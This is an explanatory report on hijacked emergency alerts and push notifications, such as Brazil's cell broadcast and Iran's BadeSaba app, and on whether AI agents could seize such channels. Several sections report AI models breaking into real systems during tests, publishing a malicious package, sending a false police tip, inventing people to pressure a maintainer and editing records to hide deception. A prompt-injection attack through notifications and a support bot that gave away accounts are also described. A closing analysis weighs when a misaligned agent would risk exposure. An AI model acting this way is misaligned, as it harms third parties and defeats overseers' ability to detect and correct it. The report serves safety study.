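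In all four cases the alarm came from genuine equipment. The Brazilian phones received their messages from real towers, the American viewers saw a real alert banner, and the people of Dallas heard the city's own sirens. People could therefore judge the alerts only by their content, which helped much more in some cases than in others. Most adults can dismiss a zombie attack, and the word "misantropia" was strange enough to suggest a prank, at least to someone fully awake. A radiological warning contains no such clue, and a siren has no message to judge.

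Digital signatures would not have helped in Brazil if the government's account is right. The intruder's alerts entered the platform through registered accounts, so a signature added at that point would have been valid, and no check by the recipient could have stopped them.

As far as published accounts show, none of the messages in these cases carried an instruction designed to hurt the people who followed it. The Brazilian alerts contained no instructions, and the zombie warning's instruction was to keep away from zombies. The cases therefore show that an intruder can deliver an official-looking message to a very large audience, but they are weak evidence of how people would respond to a credible, dangerous one. Alerts that officials have sent by mistake are better evidence of that, because some were entirely believable.

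### Did an AI agent do any of this?

No public account attributes any of the four intrusions to an AI agent. An agent is very unlikely in the American cases, because AI models that could carry out a break-in over many steps did not exist in 2013, 2017 or 2020. Capable agents did exist by the time of the Brazilian intrusion in June 2026. The police have named nobody, and the intruder could have used an AI tool without anyone outside the investigation knowing, but there is no sign of it. A person with two logins could easily have sent two quick alerts by hand, paused, and then sent eight more in a burst, and the slang and insults look like a person's attempt at a joke.

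In the Brazilian case, the intruder may have had to do little after getting in. The platform makes it easy to write an alert and choose an area, because officials have to do both in a hurry. An agent that can fill in website forms could probably manage this too. The harder part for an outsider, human or AI, is getting a working account.

An agent deployed by a civil defence agency would already have an account. If the agency in Pará used one to draft and send flood warnings, its staff would expect any mistake to affect only Pará, because the rule limited its alerts to that state. But the platform apparently did not enforce the rule on the night of 19 June, so an agent that entered the wrong area could have set off sirens in São Paulo without stealing anything or intending harm.

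## What happened when push notifications were hijacked?

A push notification comes from an app that its recipient chose to install, although it carries no siren or government name. In September 2022 an intruder used an American magazine's notifications to insult its readers. In February 2026, while Iran was being bombed, someone used an Iranian prayer app to tell the country's soldiers to desert.

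### A prayer app on the first morning of a war

The BadeSaba Calendar app keeps track of birthdays and appointments and sends five notifications a day as calls to prayer, according to *Millions receive defection alert after Iranian app hacked* (Klein, 2026). Its users were therefore used to getting notifications from it. 28 February 2026 was also the tenth day of Ramadan.

That morning the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. At 9:52 am Tehran time, shortly after the first explosions, the app displayed "Help has arrived". More messages followed over the next 30 minutes. *Hacked App Part of US/Israeli Propaganda Campaign Against Iran* (Bruce Schneier, 2026) quotes these times from a Wired report.

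Another message read "It's time for reckoning", and the armed forces were told to give up their weapons and join the people, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News. *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a warning that the regime would "pay for their cruel and merciless actions" and a promise of "amnesty and forgiveness" for anyone who helped defend the nation.

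The messages may have continued the next day. The security firm Flashpoint reported that on Sunday 1 March the app sent surrender instructions for ordinary members of the Revolutionary Guards and a list of supposedly safe places for protesters to gather (cited in Gerut, 2026, *Cyber retaliation from Iran is a problem for U.S. companies*). If Flashpoint is right, somebody could still send messages through the app a day after the first ones had made international news.

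Unlike the false alerts in Brazil, these messages contained instructions that were dangerous to follow. Soldiers who obeyed risked punishment as deserters, and protesters who went to one of the meeting places had only an unknown sender's word that it was safe.

The choice of app was probably deliberate. Hamid Kashfi, a security researcher, told Reuters that it was a smart target because government supporters use it and tend to be more religious. They would be unlikely to follow an opposition channel. Olejnik (2026), in *Information warfare in Iran*, compares the messages to leaflets dropped from aircraft and believes nobody had used push notifications this way in a real war before. The app's name would have made people look at their phones, but it probably did little to make the message more believable, because a call to desert is clearly not a prayer reminder.

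### Who sent the messages?

The Wall Street Journal reported the same day that Israel had hacked the app. It cited unnamed sources close to the matter, according to the Italian news agency LaPresse (2026). Israeli officials did not comment publicly, US Cyber Command did not immediately respond to Reuters, and nobody claimed responsibility.

Later analysts did not treat the newspaper's report as settled. CSIS noted the lack of official confirmation, and the national security website Lawfare wrote of an "alleged Israeli cyberattack". Another CSIS analysis, *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict*, still called the hack "purported". Many outlets have repeated the attribution to Israel, but this repetition is not further evidence for it.

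The timing is some independent evidence. Schneier argues that the messages came so quickly that a government was most likely behind them. He can imagine that either the United States or Israel broke in earlier and waited for a suitable moment to use the access. A private group that already had access could also have acted when it heard explosions, but it would have had only minutes to write or find its messages. Olejnik points out that the wording resembles President Trump's public offer of immunity to those who gave up. That is weaker evidence, because anyone can copy a public statement. Israeli involvement is likely given this evidence, but it isn't proven.

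Even less is known about how the intruders got in. Klein says they may have gone through the developer's own systems or an outside service. Both are plausible, because an intruder who controls either one could send notifications without breaking into the phones. Olejnik thinks the intruders must have had access for weeks or months. They almost certainly had it before 9:52 that morning, but his estimate of how long is a guess. Reuters could not reach BadeSaba's chief executive.

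None of these accounts mentions an AI agent. The operation would not have needed one to send its messages on time, since ordinary software can schedule them.

### How many people read them?

According to Klein's headline, millions received the alert. LaPresse wrote more cautiously of "potentially millions of phones". Gerut opens by saying that millions of Iranians got the notification, but later writes that it went to "potentially millions". Nobody has published a count, so these statements all depend on how many people were thought to have the app.

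The most common figure is more than 5 million downloads from Google Play, Google's app store. Google publishes download counts only in broad steps, so the true number could be nearly twice as high. The figure also excludes people who got the app elsewhere, and most people in Iran have used domestic app stores. The largest of these, Cafe Bazaar, counted more than 9 million active installations of the app in the year to March 2018.

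Olejnik gives a much higher figure of 37 million installs, without giving a source. That would be about four installs for every ten people in Iran, so the figure is more plausible as a running total over many years than as a count of current users. Such totals often count people again when they buy a new phone, and they include people who have since deleted the app. BadeSaba was therefore probably on well under 37 million phones on 28 February, and it may have been on more than 5 million.

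People with the app saw the messages only if they had allowed its notifications, their phones were online, and they looked at the screen. Klein adds that Persian speakers around the world use BadeSaba, so some recipients may have been far from Iran.

The internet shutdown makes the estimate even harder. Traffic in Iran fell by 98% that day, according to figures from the internet company Cloudflare in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), but most of the fall came too late to block the first burst of messages. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026), a study by a group that monitors Iran's internet, puts the first sharp drop at about 10:30 am and the second at about 3:30 pm. The first burst began at 9:52 am and lasted half an hour, so it would have ended shortly before the first drop.

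Web traffic rose in the hour before the cut, according to Cloudflare data reported by Filterwatch, so many Iranians were evidently online, perhaps looking for news of the explosions. But the monitoring group NetBlocks found that connectivity in Tehran and some other areas had dropped to 54% of its usual level before it collapsed to 4% nationally, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran plunges into near-total internet blackout as US-Israeli strikes continue* (2026). The article does not give a time for the 54% reading. If connections in the capital were already failing by 10 am, a large share of phones there could have missed the burst.

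The shutdown matters much more for the messages that Flashpoint reported on Sunday. By then Iranians had almost no access to the international internet, though the domestic network still worked. A notification sent through Google or Apple would have reached few phones in Iran, while an Iranian delivery service might have reached many more. Which kind of service BadeSaba used is not publicly known.

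An example with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on these conditions. Suppose 10 million phones had the app. If 60% allowed notifications, 70% of those were online and half of their owners read the message, it had 2.1 million readers. If the shares were 30%, 50% and 20%, it had 300,000. Neither set of assumptions is absurd, yet the results differ by a factor of seven even with the same number of phones.

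Screenshots posted by users are firm evidence that the messages reached some people. More people then saw the messages through those screenshots on social media, including people who had never installed the app. The app's operator or its delivery service may have records of how many notifications went out and how many phones received them, but these would not show how many people read the messages or whether the messages persuaded anyone to put down a weapon.

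A total in the hundreds of thousands or low millions seems reasonable for the first morning. The Brazilian estimate of "millions" is somewhat firmer, because cell broadcast reaches phones without an app or a working internet connection. A company deciding whether to let an AI agent send notifications can use the number of phones that have its app as an upper limit on how many the agent could reach directly, but that number is a poor estimate of how many people would read any one message.

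### Two notifications from Fast Company

The other case involved a much less serious message, but more is known about how it happened. On 25 September 2022, an intruder covered the home page of Fast Company, an American business magazine, with obscene and racist text. The company took the site down for about two hours and then restored it.

On Tuesday evening, people who followed the magazine on Apple News, an app that collects articles from many publishers, received two obscene and racist notifications about a minute apart. The magazine said that somebody had breached its content management system, the software it used to publish articles, and that the notifications were related to Sunday's attack (The Washington Times, 2022). Restoring the home page had evidently not kept the intruder out.

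The first guesses about the method were slightly different. In *Apple News sends offensive notification to Fast Company followers in apparent hack*, written that night, Hall suspected that someone had got into the publisher's Apple account. Hall thought a breach of Apple News itself very unlikely because only one publisher was affected, and the magazine's later explanation also points away from such a breach. The intruders said in a post on the magazine's website that they had used a password shared across many accounts. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Fast Company disables website after cyberattack results in 'vile' push alerts, posts* (2022) repeats this claim from The Verge, but the magazine does not appear to have confirmed it.

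Apple did not approve notifications before they went out. According to Hall, it wanted publishers to send them as freely as they posted on their own websites. Apple could therefore act only after people had seen the messages, and it disabled Fast Company's channel that evening. Hall suggested that Apple could check notifications for certain words first. Such a filter would probably have stopped these two plainly abusive notifications, but it would have done little to stop a message like "Help has arrived", which contains no suspicious words.

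As in Brazil, the recovery took far longer than the intrusion. The websites of the magazine, its sister publication, Inc., and their parent company stayed offline for eight days. Brendan Vaughan, the magazine's editor-in-chief, called keeping them offline a "painful decision" that allowed a thorough investigation. The investigation found that the attackers had not accessed any customers' personal information.

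Nobody has suggested that an AI agent was involved, but the case is relevant to companies that use agents. If the magazine's explanation is right, access to the software for publishing articles was enough to send notifications to readers' phones. A publisher might give an agent access to similar software to correct spelling or add headlines, without noticing that this also lets the agent send notifications.

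### When an AI assistant reads the notification

In both cases the messages were meant for people. AI assistants on phones now also process notifications to summarise them (sometimes wrongly), read them aloud or answer them. This creates a risk of prompt injection, because anyone who can make a notification appear on a phone can put text in front of the assistant.

In June 2026, researchers at the security company SafeBreach showed that specially written messages arriving as notifications from WhatsApp, Slack and several other apps could steer Gemini, Google's assistant, on Android phones. Jungco (2026) reports in *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* that the messages could change Gemini's responses to its user and make a message seem to come from a trusted contact. They could also make Gemini use tools connected to it, or leave false information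 in the memory it uses in later conversations. The attacker did not need to install anything on the victim's phone.

The finding is more worrying because Google had already added protections after the researchers' company showed that calendar invitations could manipulate Gemini. Or Yair, who led the new research, found a way past them. Google then improved the server software that screens such text, so users got the fix without updating the app. Users can also turn off Gemini's access to their notifications. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the weakness in a real attack. Yair told the security publication Dark Reading that developers should distrust anything from outside, because "all external input is a potential instruction".

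The SafeBreach researchers tested one assistant by sending messages through ordinary messaging apps. They did not take over an app's notification channel, and there is no report that the BadeSaba messages affected anybody's assistant. But the two cases together suggest that a hijacked channel might reach software as well as people. This would matter because a weakness in one copy of an assistant may be present in every other copy, whereas most people will ignore a strange message and those who respond will do so in different ways.

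There are good reasons to doubt that this would happen on a large scale. Google has fixed the known weakness, and the published finding covered one assistant and notifications from messaging and social apps, not from calendars or news services. Phones run different assistants with different settings, many owners have not let theirs read notifications, and an assistant may not act on a notification until its user asks about it. No mass case is known. An estimate of the danger would have to start with the number of phones on which an assistant can both read notifications and act on them in a consequential way. That number is certainly much smaller than the number of phones that can display a message.

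## How close are AI agents to holding or taking such a channel?

No public report describes an AI agent sending an unauthorised message on a mass-reach channel, but parts of such an event have happened separately. AI tools already write and rewrite messages for the public, an AI assistant has given intruders control of prominent Instagram accounts, and agents under test have broken into real organisations' computers. The likelihood of these parts occurring together depends on how well agents can break in and whether an agent would have any reason to want an audience.

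### AI tools that write the message

In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias reached the US Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama published a graphic he had made with a chatbot to show where the storm might bring a jet of especially high winds. The graphic was inaccurate. Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, describes the incident in Bittle's *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (2026). She said the manager wanted local people to focus on the risk, and the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do".

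A person published the graphic, so the chatbot never had the authority to send it. The error still reached the public under an official's name. It also came from a sincere request, so a rule against malicious use would not have prevented it.

Most emergency agencies don't permit their staff to use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts think many staff already do. They have good reason to want help writing warnings. As Bittle explains, emergency managers tend to write in jargon and leave out information they assume people already have, and a clearer warning could save lives. Hundreds of companies now sell AI tools to emergency managers, though many are for other work, such as assessing flood damage.

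Most known tools for writing alerts leave the sending to a person. Guidehouse's *Harnessing AI with emergency alerts and warnings* describes an early feasibility study, using a Maryland county as its example, of an "Alert Assistant" that would help officials word their warnings. Some vendors go further. EMS1's *BEACON*, based on an interview with the company behind the platform of that name, presents AI as a way for emergency managers to distribute information as well as analyse it. Software that distributes messages is closer to having the authority to send them than software that drafts them, but how close depends on whether an official must still approve each message.

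Such a tool may warn of a danger that doesn't exist, depending on its instructions. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) tested a storm-preparedness assistant built on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, by replaying real situations, including 32 in which no official alert was in force. With access to official alert data and neutral instructions, the assistant raised some alarm in 28 of the 32. With the instructions written for the actual product, it raised none. A single sentence in those instructions explained part of the difference.

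The assistant also made the opposite mistake. When it had neutral instructions and could not see official alerts, it implied that conditions were calm in 26 of 69 cases where a warning was active. Fadurudeen found that such systems can also mistake the National Weather Service's test messages for real alerts.

The study was small, one person labelled the answers, and worrying one user is different from sending an alert to a county. But the instructions had a very large effect. Even if an agency tested a drafting tool thoroughly, the tool could behave quite differently after someone tidied up its instructions a month later.

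The best-known case of AI putting false statements into notifications comes from Apple. In late 2024 its phones began condensing several notifications into a one-line summary. In December a summary of BBC News notifications falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Another, of New York Times notifications, falsely stated that Benjamin Netanyahu had been arrested. In January 2025 a third named the winner of a darts championship before the final took place. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps that month.

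The software only summarised text, so it was not an agent, and it had no permission to send anything. It rewrote messages after the newsroom's last check and showed them beside the newsroom's name. Each phone generated its own summary from the notifications it had received, so two readers could see different errors. Nobody has published how many people saw each one. An agent that wrote the original notification would put the same error on every phone.

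Apple took about a month to suspend the summaries after the BBC first complained, whereas Brazilian officials took their alert platform offline within minutes of the last false alert. Intruders' messages are obviously unwanted, but the summaries were a feature Apple had chosen to offer, and they usually worked, so Apple had a reason to keep them running while it looked for a fix. An organisation whose own agent makes occasional mistakes will be tempted to do the same.

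### An assistant that gave accounts away

Meta had given an AI support assistant the power to help people locked out of their Instagram accounts. Around 31 May 2026, intruders used it to take over other people's accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that pro-Iranian images and messages briefly appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The beauty retailer Sephora also lost control of its account, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta's AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026).

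Meta's AI support chatbot handed over accounts without valid proof of ownership, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Helpdesk Hijack* (2026), and Meta issued an emergency patch. On 1 June a Meta spokesman said the company had resolved the issue and was securing the affected accounts, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*.

The famous accounts were a tiny share of the total. Intruders probably hijacked 20,225 accounts, a figure that Roth (2026), in *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta's AI chatbot*, takes from a notice Meta filed with the state of Maine. It is less clear how long the hijacking went on. Krebs on Security reports that instructions for the trick spread that weekend, while Malwarebytes writes that attackers had been using it for months. Both can be true if a few people knew the trick before it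 became public.

Meta blamed a bug for the intrusions, but Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, blamed the design, because Meta had connected a chatbot to the whole account recovery process. In his view the case hardly counts as prompt injection, since the intruders had little need to disguise what they wanted. A patch solved the problem if Meta is right, but if Willison is right, any company that lets an agent decide who owns an account is taking the same risk, whatever model it uses. The published facts fit both explanations. A missing check let the intruders in, but it was so damaging only because the assistant could act on its own decision.

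The assistant gave people the authority to post from the account, and they posted the images themselves. That authority was enough for the intrusion, just as valid credentials were in Brazil. A large Instagram account is a weaker channel than cell broadcast, because followers see a post only if they open the app and the app shows it to them. Even so, no other known case links an AI agent so closely to an intrusion on a mass-reach channel.

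An organisation can keep agents away from its alert software and still be exposed. If an agent handles its staff's password problems, that agent indirectly influences who can send alerts.

### Agents that went beyond their task

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder, though it had none. Anthropic had told it to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website's records show that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police.

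*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only on 7 October, when Anthropic told them, and that they criticised the company for the delay. False alerts are discovered much sooner because so many people receive them.

The tip is a small, real example of an agent sending false information to a public authority without anyone's approval. It shows that a model may submit a real form even when its developer wanted it to stop. It is poor evidence that an agent could send a public alert, because anyone can fill in a tip form, while alert software requires an account.

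The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or reached data that a website had put behind a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal. It describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete its task as given.

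How often this happens is unknown. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic published neither the number of incidents nor the number of records it searched. The company has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works reliably.

The break-ins earlier in the summer were more serious. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In September the company added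 a fourth incident, from January.

The models in these incidents were doing security exercises that required them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online. They got into the real systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The two organisations that Anthropic initially managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

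Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry that programmers worldwide use. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it, including one at a security company the model had not encountered before. Of the disclosed incidents, this is the closest to mass distribution, although the package went to machines and the model published it only for its exercise. An agent could likewise put something in front of the public as a step towards a narrow goal, without seeking public attention.

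In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had been told that everything was simulated. But by September it had concluded that two faults in the models had contributed: "biased reasoning", a habit of explaining away evidence that the internet was real, and "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

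The change rests on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its run and edited the evidence it saw. When the signs that the internet was real were clearer, the model mentioned possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far these figures apply outside a simulation.

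Confusion between real and simulated systems would be a particular problem in emergency alerting, where both exist side by side. An agent that prepared alerts for an American authority might work in both IPAWS and the training copy of IPAWS. If it tended to assume it was in a simulation, it could send a practice warning to the public. Nobody has reported such a case, and an agency could prevent it by giving the agent access only to the training copy.

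The agents in these incidents attacked computers, but in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, also caught agents trying to deceive people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35.

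In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also messaged real people directly, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

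A faulty setup explains part of this. In a number of runs, the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe it could solve the exercise only by going beyond its intended scope. But in some runs an agent behaved this way even with the correct instructions. AISI was also one of two testing organisations that reported new cases on 4 August. In some of those cases the models did compromise outside systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

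OpenAI has twice paused work on its models over security concerns like these. It announced the first pause in August, after the Hugging Face break-in (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The second lasted from 20 September to 1 October and came after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company now trains its most capable models without live internet access.

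After the first pause, OpenAI set up monitoring that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they have to pause the run. The company has since built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, though somebody has to notice a problem before giving that order. These delays are short for a training run that lasts for weeks, but they would be long on an alert channel, since the intruder in Brazil sent eight alerts in about three minutes.

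Almost all of these incidents happened in tests or internal research, often with safeguards switched off. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the filters on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents. But ordinary use is changing. OpenAI found that an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways that its existing tests had missed, because persistence gives a model more opportunities to do something nobody wants.

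None of the disclosed incidents is known to have involved a broadcaster, an alert platform or a notification account. Anthropic has kept most of the affected organisations anonymous, so outsiders can't fully check this.

### How well can agents break in?

AISI tests agents' cyber capabilities on simulated networks called cyber ranges. Around May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts and a second, which no model had completed before, in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Anthropic has released several stronger models since, so agents can now do more than these results show.

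Claude models broke into real organisations that had their own defences, and at least two of those organisations did not notice. The evidence therefore does not come only from simulated networks, which may be easier to break into than real ones. Anthropic puts the models' active work in each run of the exercises at roughly 10 to 34 hours.

Developers take the ability seriously enough to restrict it. Anthropic launched its newest model in November 2026 in two versions. It offered the public Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for the other version, Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the company's launch announcement.

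Such restrictions provide only temporary protection. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it afterwards. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 6-7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If the gap has stayed the same, open-weight models should reach the level of AISI's May results around the end of 2026. This projection is rough because Epoch AI and AISI may measure ability differently.

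For many mass-reach channels, skill is probably no longer the main obstacle. Weak security or valid logins seem to have been enough in the radio, Montana and Brazilian cases, and the best agents have broken into systems at least as well protected as a device with its default password. But none of these results shows that an agent could get into a national broadcaster's systems or past the checks at the US alert gateway, which are harder targets. None of the published tests described here used a copy of such a network.

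An agent able to take over a channel also wouldn't necessarily try. In the known incidents, agents broke into systems because someone had set them an exercise that required it. An agent that books advertising for a radio station has no such instruction and would need some other reason to seek access to the transmitter.

### Would an agent want an audience?

A misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues a goal its developers and users did not intend, might have such a reason. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve if an agent has more resources and nobody can switch it off. People control the resources and the off switch, so being able to change what millions of people believe or do would help an agent pursue nearly any goal, even if nobody had trained it to seek attention. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that persuasion at scale could help such an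 AI gain power.

They also pointed out that an attempt to gain power could expose the agent. People who discover what it is doing can shut it down or retrain it, and it then loses everything it might have achieved later. The attempt is worthwhile for the agent only if p × G is greater than e × L, where p is the probability that the attempt succeeds, G is the gain if it does, e is the probability that the attempt exposes the agent, and L is the loss if that happens.

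Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quiet action and a seized broadcast each have a 50% chance of success. If the quiet action has a 10% chance of exposing the agent, it is worthwhile when the gain from success is more than a fifth of the loss from exposure. If the broadcast has a 90% chance of exposing the agent, the gain must be more than 1.8 times the loss, which is nine times the minimum for the quiet action.

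Past intrusions by humans suggest that seizing a channel usually brings only a modest gain. Most known broadcast takeovers were short, and the rightful owner can use its other channels to contradict the intruder. An agent that seized a channel would typically get to send one message, and people would then try hard to find out who sent it.

Those people often fail, however. Nobody has publicly identified the man in the Max Headroom mask, the author of the zombie alerts or the intruder in Houston. The public always learns that something happened, but not necessarily who did it, so the chance of exposure may be well below 90%. An agent would probably find it harder than those intruders to stay anonymous, because it runs on someone's computers and the company running it usually keeps records of what it does. This protection is much weaker if the agent runs on a stolen or privately downloaded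 model.

Seizing a channel could also make sense for an agent with little to lose from exposure, such as one that expected its developer to replace it the next day, or for one that needed only a few minutes of public confusion. In either case, the agent would have to plan ahead, understand its own situation and care about something beyond its current task.

The known incidents show little sign of such an agent. In the four break-ins, Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned exercise. AISI thinks the deception it saw was a by-product of pursuing the task. Both judgements depend partly on reading the models' written reasoning, which is not always reliable. Anthropic has admitted that in July it relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

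In some tests, models have pursued aims of their own. Anthropic has collected cases in which a model acted against a user's instructions in order to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human co-worker. In each case, the model worked quietly on a few people or records. The agent that AISI caught covered its tracks when challenged, which also suggests that deceptive agents tend to avoid attention. The inequality predicts this, but a handful of cases supports it only weakly.

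By the same reasoning, a misaligned agent would prefer legitimate sending authority to a stolen channel. An agent that a company trusts to write notifications every day could slant them slightly for months, and it would have a strong reason not to send anything outrageous. A misaligned agent that is good at planning would therefore probably not attempt a dramatic takeover, though one that is bad at planning might.

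### Mistakes and misuse

The dispute about motive doesn't affect the other two routes. The Alabama graphic, Apple's false headlines and the Philadelphia tip all came from software that performed its intended task badly. The people who took over the Instagram accounts had their own motives, so the assistant didn't need one.

Human misuse is the most advanced route, because intruders have already posted messages from the accounts of well-known institutions. It also becomes easier as agents improve, since a person trying to break into a channel can now hand much of the work to software. The risk from error depends mainly on how much authority organisations give agents. As long as an official reads and sends every alert, a bad draft can do harm only if the official misses the mistake. If an agency lets an agent send alerts by itself to save minutes during a flood, the agent's false alerts go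 straight to the public.

The best reason to doubt that a scheming agent would seize a channel is that it would risk exposure. That risk wouldn't deter an agent that wrongly believes a dam has burst, since it has no reason to keep quiet, or people like those who defaced the Instagram accounts, who wanted everyone to see.

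## How do people react to a false warning?

Most of the harm from a false alert comes from what people do after they receive it. Disaster researchers have mostly found calmer reactions than the mass panic many people expect, though false alerts have put people in danger in other ways.

### What counts as panic?

People use "panic" for anything from a racing heart to a stampede. In a 1954 article, the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli defined it more narrowly, as acute fear with a loss of self-control, followed by flight in which people stop reasoning and ignore everyone else. He thought it most likely when people feared being trapped and felt powerless and alone. By this definition, someone who runs out of a burning building holding a child's hand is frightened but not panicking.

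Panic is rare in disasters. The sociologist Lee Clarke reviewed decades of research in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002) and concluded that people in disasters usually maintain their ordinary social ties and often help strangers. Most people who could still get out of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 left in an orderly way. Clarke also worried that officials who believe in mass panic may withhold information the public needs.

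This conclusion depends partly on the narrow definition. Quarantelli would not say that a thousand parents who drive too fast to reach their children had panicked, because they are neither irrational nor selfish, but they can still cause a fatal crash. Much of the disagreement over whether an alert "caused panic" is about what the word means, so it's more useful to ask what people did.

### Martians in New Jersey and in Quito

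The most famous story of mass panic is about Orson Welles's radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, which the American network CBS broadcast on 30 October 1938, partly in the form of news bulletins about a Martian landing in New Jersey. Newspapers reported terror across the country. The psychologist Hadley Cantril later estimated that about six million people had heard the play and that a little over one million of them had been frightened. Even by that estimate, about four in five listeners were not frightened. Cantril interviewed only 135 people, most of whom he chose because the broadcast had upset them.

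Historians now think the audience was much smaller. Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow pointed out in 2013 that a ratings company had telephoned about 5,000 households that evening, and only 2% said they were listening to Welles. They argue that newspapers exaggerated the fright because radio was taking their advertising. A. Brad Schwartz, who read almost 2,000 letters listeners wrote afterwards, found that some were terrified but few fled.

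On 12 February 1949, Radio Quito in Ecuador broadcast a version of *The War of the Worlds*. It interrupted a music programme with reports of a Martian attack near the city, and actors imitated officials. Frightened people ran into the streets. When the station admitted that the attack was fiction, a crowd stoned and set fire to the building that the station shared with the newspaper *El Comercio*. Accounts of the death toll differ, but at least six people died.

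In Quito, a false broadcast led to deaths within hours, but the deaths came from an attack on the people who had sent the message, which began after the audience had learned the truth. Research on flight from danger barely covers this kind of anger. A milder form appeared after the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018, when employees of the agency responsible received death threats.

### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

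The Hawaii alert is the best available evidence on how people react to a credible false warning. At 8:07 am on Saturday 13 January 2018, phones across the state displayed "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." Television and radio carried a similar warning. North Korea had been testing long-range missiles, and one fired at Hawaii would have arrived in about 12 to 15 minutes. A correction reached phones only after 38 minutes.

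*Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) reports that the federal inquiry found the employee who sent the alert had mistaken an exercise for a real attack. The FCC blamed human error and inadequate safeguards. The employee had a valid account and meant to warn the public. An AI agent that misread an exercise could make the same error while also trying to warn the public.

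Ling and Oppegaard (2021) surveyed 418 people who had experienced the alert. In the survey, 28% said they had believed it at first, 45% had been unsure and 27% had not believed it. About a quarter (27%) had not checked any other source. Respondents already knew that no missile had come when they answered, so some may remember being more sceptical than they were.

A second survey, reported in *Death was not in the agenda for the day* (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019), found that people looked for more information and watched what others were doing, which disaster researchers call "milling". Most respondents did not take shelter immediately, according to the University of Georgia's summary of the study, *Don't panic*, which says that the result of the alert "was not panic". The researchers recruited volunteers through social media and email, so people who look for news online were probably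 overrepresented.

People who tried to confirm the missile alert got different answers. Outdoor sirens should have followed a real alert, and some residents dismissed the warning because they heard none, but sirens did sound on parts of Oahu. Someone who turned on the television might have seen the same alert and taken it as confirmation, although both messages came from one employee's mistake. When a single account can send alerts on several channels, a second channel may only repeat the first one's error.

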